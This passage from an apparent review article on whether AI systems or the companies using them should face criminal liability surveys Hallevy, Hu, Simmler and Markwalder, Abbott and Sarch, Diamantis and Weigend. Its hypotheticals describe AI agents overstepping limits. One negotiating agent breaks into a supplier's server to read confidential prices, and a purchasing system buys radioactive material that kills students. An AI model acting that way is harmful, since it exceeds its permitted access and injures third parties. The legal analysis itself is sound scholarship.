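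The article makes a similar point about deterrence. The fine falls on the company and its stockholders, but the managers choose whether to break the law. The article would therefore punish only the individuals who freely caused the crime, and nobody if there were none. It questions whether we should call something a criminal when no person has done anything blameworthy, which is the situation many advocates of punishing AI systems start from.

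If these critics are right, Hallevy's demand for consistency is much weaker, because a legal system can be consistent by convicting neither companies nor machines. He can answer that many countries convict companies and are unlikely to stop, but a country may keep a doubtful practice because it is useful and still have good reason not to extend it. Weigend describes corporate criminal liability as a product of "crime-preventive pragmatism", and a pragmatic justification has to be made again for each new type of defendant.

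Rejecting corporate liability would not settle what to do about AI systems, though. Hasnas's objection depends on a corporation having innocent members, and an AI system has no members, although its owner may be innocent. The free-will objection is harder to answer. No employees control an AI system from within, but developers and users give it its goals, so it isn't obviously freer than a company.

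### Teams of AI agents

Bhargava and Velasquez wrote in 2019 that AI agents do not consist of other agents. By 2026 this is often untrue, because developers commonly run AI systems as teams in which one agent divides up a task and others carry out the parts. Such a team acts through its members and, like a company, can continue while individual members change.

A court could treat the coordinating agent as the team's "directing mind", by analogy with the identification doctrine. It would then have to decide whether that agent had knowledge or intent, the same question it faced with a single system. Deterrence also depends on the members' goals. Shareholders who lose money may replace the board. An AI agent might be able to reorganise its team after a penalty, but it would have a reason to do so only if the penalty affected its goals.

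## Writers who keep part of the analogy

Several writers find Hallevy's comparison with corporations useful, though they accept the objection that the precedent of convicting companies shows only that courts can convict a non-human defendant, and does not by itself give them a reason to convict an AI system. Some ask, as Hallevy does, whether an AI system could be a defendant, but look for a justification beyond that precedent. Others would prosecute the company that uses the AI system rather than the system itself.

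### Why punish a robot?

In *Robot Criminals*, Hu (2019) gives reasons for punishing robots that, on Hu's reading, Hallevy leaves out. Hu argues that criminal law censures wrongful conduct, and that calling a robot a criminal would censure its conduct when it falls below the minimum moral standards society requires of it. A conviction might also ease the emotional harm to victims, especially if no human was blameworthy enough to convict. Hu adds that prosecuting robots could help identify the people to blame and encourage those who deal with robots to police themselves. Makers, trainers and owners would remain liable for their own crimes.

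Hu would convict only robots that can make nontrivial moral decisions, can communicate those decisions to humans, and are permitted to act without immediate human supervision. This class is much narrower than Hallevy's and excludes a program that only steers around obstacles. Some current AI models might qualify, since they readily explain why they refuse a request, although the reasons a model gives aren't always the ones that produced its behaviour.

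Hu uses corporations to argue that a robot with moral algorithms would be a moral agent. A company has an internal decision structure, the procedures and lines of authority through which it makes decisions. On one view of companies, anything done under that structure is done for the company's own reasons and is therefore intentional. Hu thinks a robot's moral algorithms have a similar function, so an act that follows from them is done for the robot's own reasons. This account of moral agency is functional because it depends on how a decision is made, not on whether the agent feels anything. Hu concedes that robots are much more plausible moral agents on a less human-centred account.

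The comparison helps only people who already think that companies are moral agents. Even they might hesitate, because a company's own members can rewrite its decision structure, while a robot's algorithms usually come from an outside developer. But Hu answers the question Hallevy left open. Censure and comfort for victims do not require the robot to care about its punishment, so these reasons hold even if a fine cannot deter a machine. The more practical reasons are weaker. For example, investigators can find out who made a mistake without prosecuting the machine, as they do after air crashes.

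### Who can break a norm?

Simmler and Markwalder's *Guilty Robots?* (2018) also takes a functional approach, but it starts from what criminal law does for society. Traditional doctrine blames offenders because they could have acted otherwise, which nobody can prove about any defendant, human or not. Simmler and Markwalder argue that in practice courts treat people as free because everyone else does, and that society might one day treat robots the same way.

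Simmler and Markwalder's test depends on the difference between two kinds of expectation. If a lift keeps breaking down, you stop relying on it. If a neighbour steals your bicycle, you may buy a better lock, but you still insist that neighbours must not steal. They call the first kind cognitive and the second normative. Criminal law exists to keep normative expectations stable, and punishing the thief confirms that the rule still holds. In criminal law, a person is anyone or anything to which society attributes the capacity to disappoint a normative expectation.

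Companies pass this test because people hold them to rules, and a company that breaks a rule can make others doubt whether the rule still counts. In 2018, Simmler and Markwalder thought robots did not yet pass, because people would respond to a harmful robot more or less as they respond to the lift.

This explains why the law convicts companies without implying that it must convict robots. Some writers have proposed making robots "electronic persons", which might work for paying damages. Simmler and Markwalder argue that a legislature could not extend this status to criminal law until people already saw robots as persons, because punishment would otherwise have no symbolic force. They give less weight to the objection that a robot cannot experience punishment, since companies can hardly experience it either and criminologists still disagree about how far punishment deters human offenders.

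Weigend considers this probably the most sophisticated argument for holding robots criminally responsible, and accepts that a claim about the future is hard to disprove. But Weigend finds the term "criminal sanctions" rather old-fashioned in such a system, because it relies on ideas of censure, blame and retribution that suit human beings better.

Another problem is that the test may favour machines that look human. Simmler and Markwalder expect humanoid robots to be a main focus of the debate, and they cite an experiment in which people avoided lying to one for fear of hurting its feelings. Under this test, a robot with a friendly face could become a person in criminal law long before a trading program that does far more damage.

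### What the public wants

In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, Gabriel Lima, Meeyoung Cha and colleagues (2021) surveyed 3,315 US residents about their reactions to harmful machines. They recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant read a short story about harm in medicine or war caused by an AI program, a robot or a human, acting either under human supervision or completely autonomously. Participants rated the culprit's responsibility, its awareness and the punishment it deserved on a four-point scale from 0 to 3.

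Participants gave the machines an average punishment score of 1.42, against 2.41 for the humans. They wanted to punish the machines even though they thought the machines had little awareness of what they were doing, rating it at 0.54, against 1.92 for the humans. They assigned more punishment to autonomous culprits than to supervised ones.

Before reading the story, participants whose culprit was a machine answered questions on a five-point scale from −2 to 2. On average, they doubted that punishing a machine would achieve retribution (−0.89) or deter it from future offences (−0.75). They also opposed giving machines assets (−0.96) or physical independence (−0.55), which Gabriel Lima and colleagues treat as preconditions for civil and criminal liability respectively. A replication with a demographically representative sample of 244 people produced similar results.

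It isn't clear why people want a punishment that they expect to fail. The researchers suggest that the aim may be reform, because participants thought machines could learn from their wrongdoing (0.55). However, participants who believed this more strongly were no keener to punish (correlation −0.02), which counts against the suggestion.

The results give Simmler and Markwalder mixed support. Many people already respond to a harmful machine partly as they would to a wrongdoer, but they don't think it has the awareness that usually goes with guilt. The results support Hu less than one might expect, because people who doubt that punishing a machine achieves retribution may take little comfort in its conviction. Participants also wanted to punish the people and companies around the machine, such as its manufacturer, as well as the machine itself. These findings predate ChatGPT, and attitudes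 may have changed since.

### A case built and then rejected

Abbott and Sarch (2019), in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, warn that punishing machines to satisfy a public desire for retaliation, however strong, would be close to mob justice. They still build a more careful case for punishing AI than Hallevy does, but then decide against it.

They focus on what they call Hard AI Crimes, in which a machine in effect commits a crime and no identifiable person has acted with criminal fault. In one of their examples, Harvard uses an AI system to buy class materials for new students. The system learns from online discussions of engineering projects to buy radioactive material on the dark web and has it delivered to student housing, where students die. The programmers and the university took reasonable care, and nobody could reasonably have foreseen the purchase, so no one was negligent. No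 one intended the deaths, and no one committed a lesser crime on which a court could base liability for them.

The first difficulty in convicting an AI system is that it seems to have no guilty mind. Abbott and Sarch consider three ways around this. One is for a court to attribute a human being's fault to the system, as it does for companies under respondeat superior. But a company consists of people who act for it, whereas there may be no person with a guilty mind behind an AI system. The approach works best where there is such a person, but it is least needed there because prosecutors can usually charge that person already.

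The second way is to create strict liability offences for AI systems. Abbott and Sarch think the usual objection to strict liability, that it punishes the innocent, matters less for a machine that has no interests to harm. Most crimes still require a voluntary act, meaning one guided by conscious thought. A legislature could avoid this requirement by giving AI systems legal duties to prevent certain harms and punishing them for omissions, much as English courts first convicted corporations for failing to mend bridges. But convictions without fault would weaken the condemnation that was supposed to be one of the benefits.

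The third way is to define intent, knowledge and recklessness for machines directly. Abbott and Sarch use a theory on which offenders are culpable when their actions show insufficient regard for legally protected interests. Experts could explain to a court how a system processes information, and the court could decide whether the system had taken those interests into account and given them too little weight. This requires more than Hallevy's definition of knowledge does. Abbott and Sarch admit that the approach would need much more theoretical and technical work before courts could use it.

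Abbott and Sarch conclude that the case for punishing AI is coherent and that punishment could bring some benefits, including deterring developers, owners and users. But an AI system would need legal personality before anyone could charge it. In principle, that personality could carry duties without rights, but Abbott and Sarch worry that rights would follow anyway, and they cite the history of corporations as a warning. In 1933 the US Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis argued that corporations with too many rights could come to dominate the state. The Court has since expanded corporate rights to political speech and recognised a company's claim to religious belief. Treating AI systems as offenders might also encourage people to overestimate how much the systems resemble humans.

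Abbott and Sarch would instead make a "Responsible Person" answerable for each system. For a commercial product, this would be the manufacturer or supplier. For other systems, it would be the owner, or failing that the developer, or failing that the user. They note that the Responsible Person could be a corporation. The Responsible Person would have statutory duties of supervision and care, with criminal penalties for breaching them negligently or recklessly. If the Responsible Person had met every duty, as the people in the Harvard example might have, no one would be convicted, and victims would depend on civil liability or a compensation fund. Abbott and Sarch seem willing to accept this.

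### Algorithms as employees

The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis has developed a way of using corporate law against companies that rely on AI. *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020) argues that because the law defines a company's misconduct in terms of its employees' misconduct, companies would become increasingly immune to civil and criminal liability as they automated. For example, a bank that replaces its loan officers with a program may go on unlawfully refusing the same applicants while having fewer employees whose actions count against it.

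*Algorithms Acting Badly* (Diamantis 2021) proposes that the law treat an algorithm's conduct as the conduct of the company that controls it and benefits from it. Control means the power to design the algorithm, change it, override its decisions or switch it off. Diamantis thinks control alone would cover too many companies, so the company must also benefit. *Employed Algorithms* (Diamantis 2022) requires the control and the benefits to be substantial. A company that "employs" an algorithm in this sense would be liable for the harm the algorithm causes as if the algorithm were a human employee.

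In Diamantis's version of the analogy, the AI system resembles an employee and the company remains the defendant. Hallevy's version has trouble with the fact that companies act through people. Diamantis avoids much of this trouble by adding software to the things through which companies act. A penalty also reaches managers who can do something about the algorithm.

Diamantis (2020), in *Who Pays for AI Injury?*, describes the change as a modest extension of corporate law's principles. That seems right for the external element of a crime. The fault element is harder, because a court can attribute an employee's intent to the company only if the employee had that intent. For offences that require intent or knowledge, a court would have to decide what it means for an algorithm to intend or know something, or treat the algorithm as if it did.

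### Weigend's condition

Weigend rejects the analogy between robots and companies but still thinks companies could be criminally liable for their robots, partly because a firm could otherwise escape liability by replacing its staff with machines. Weigend finds Diamantis's combination of control and benefit sensible, since ordinary corporate liability also assumes that the company had to supervise the employee and stood to gain from what the employee did.

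However, Weigend would not automatically transfer a robot's "guilt" to its company. The robot has made no blameworthy decision to transfer, so the company would in effect be liable whenever its robot caused harm. Weigend thinks this would be hard to reconcile with European ideas of criminal justice and would probably discourage useful technology. Weigend prefers to base liability on organisational fault, such as failing to check that robots work properly or using one without being able to predict that it will act safely.

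Prosecutors would therefore have to prove that the company was at least negligent and could have avoided the harm with proper diligence. Weigend compares the company to a dog owner. Nobody can predict everything a dog will do, but an owner who knows it tends to bite can train it and keep it on a lead. Weigend would expect management to organise the supervision of robots because it is so important. The rule could therefore also work in countries that convict companies only when managers are at fault.

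Weigend wants a separate statute for these cases that would apply only when nobody can trace the harm to a particular human source. The statute would have to say which company is liable. For a self-driving car, this might be the designer, the manufacturer, the software firm, the seller or a corporate owner, and Weigend does not choose among them.

### An AI agent breaks in

Suppose a coffee wholesaler uses an AI agent to negotiate with suppliers. The agent finds a weakness in one supplier's server, breaks in and reads its confidential price list, which saves the wholesaler $200,000. No employee intended or foresaw the break-in. Assume the offence is knowingly entering a computer system without permission.

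| | Who is convicted? | On what ground? | Who bears the penalty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallevy | The agent | It entered the system and "knew" that it had no permission | Formally the agent, in practice whoever loses the use of it |
| Diamantis | The wholesaler | It controlled the agent and benefited from the break-in | The wholesaler, and through it the shareholders |
| Weigend | The wholesaler, if it was at least negligent | It failed to take care that would have prevented the break-in | The wholesaler, and through it the shareholders |

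Hallevy could say that the agent received and processed a message refusing it access, which satisfies his definition of knowledge. Employees would also be liable for negligence, where the law allows it, if a reasonable person would have foreseen the break-in. Otherwise, the agent is the only offender. The court could delete it, but the wholesaler could immediately start another copy and would keep the money it saved. If the agent runs on a model rented from an AI developer, deleting the model would mainly punish the developer and its other customers.

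Diamantis's rule covers the wholesaler because the wholesaler chose the agent's task, could have stopped the agent and gained from what it did. The court would still need to treat the agent's apparent knowledge like an employee's. The developer earned a fee and, because it designed the model, may also have had substantial control. A prosecutor might reasonably pursue both companies.

Under Weigend's proposal, the result depends on what the wholesaler did beforehand. If it gave the agent unrestricted internet access and nobody checked its activity, a conviction would be fair. If it had tested the agent, limited its access and monitored it properly, the wholesaler would be acquitted and the supplier would have to seek compensation.

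Weigend's version seems fairest to a careful company, though it requires prosecutors to prove more. Proper diligence may be hard to define while companies are still learning how to supervise AI agents. That should get easier as incidents accumulate, because a company that has read about other firms' agents breaking into computers has more warning of the risk, much like the owner of a dog known to bite.

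### The law so far

In a 2017 report, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider "electronic personality" for robots. The proposal concerned compensation for damage, not crime. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against giving robots legal personality. Weigend notes that the Commission did not take up the idea in its 2021 proposal for the AI Act, which relied mainly on regulating the sale of certain AI systems and holding manufacturers and users responsible.

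A 2016 Michigan provision comes closer to putting a machine in a human's legal position, because it treats an automated driving system as the driver when a court decides whether traffic law was followed. But the commentator Clint Westbrook, whom Weigend cites, concludes from the provision that manufacturers should be liable when a failure in their hardware or software causes the offence.

Police have occasionally seized machines. Abbott and Sarch describe the Random Darknet Shopper, an art project that spent $100 in bitcoin each week on an online marketplace and sent its purchases to a Swiss gallery. In 2015 it bought Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport, and Swiss police seized it and its purchases. They later returned everything except the Ecstasy, and the prosecutor accepted that possessing the drug had been a reasonable way to provoke public debate. In 1982 police confiscated a robot and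 considered citing its owner for advertising without a permit, but filed no charges. In both cases the police treated the machine much like any other seized property.
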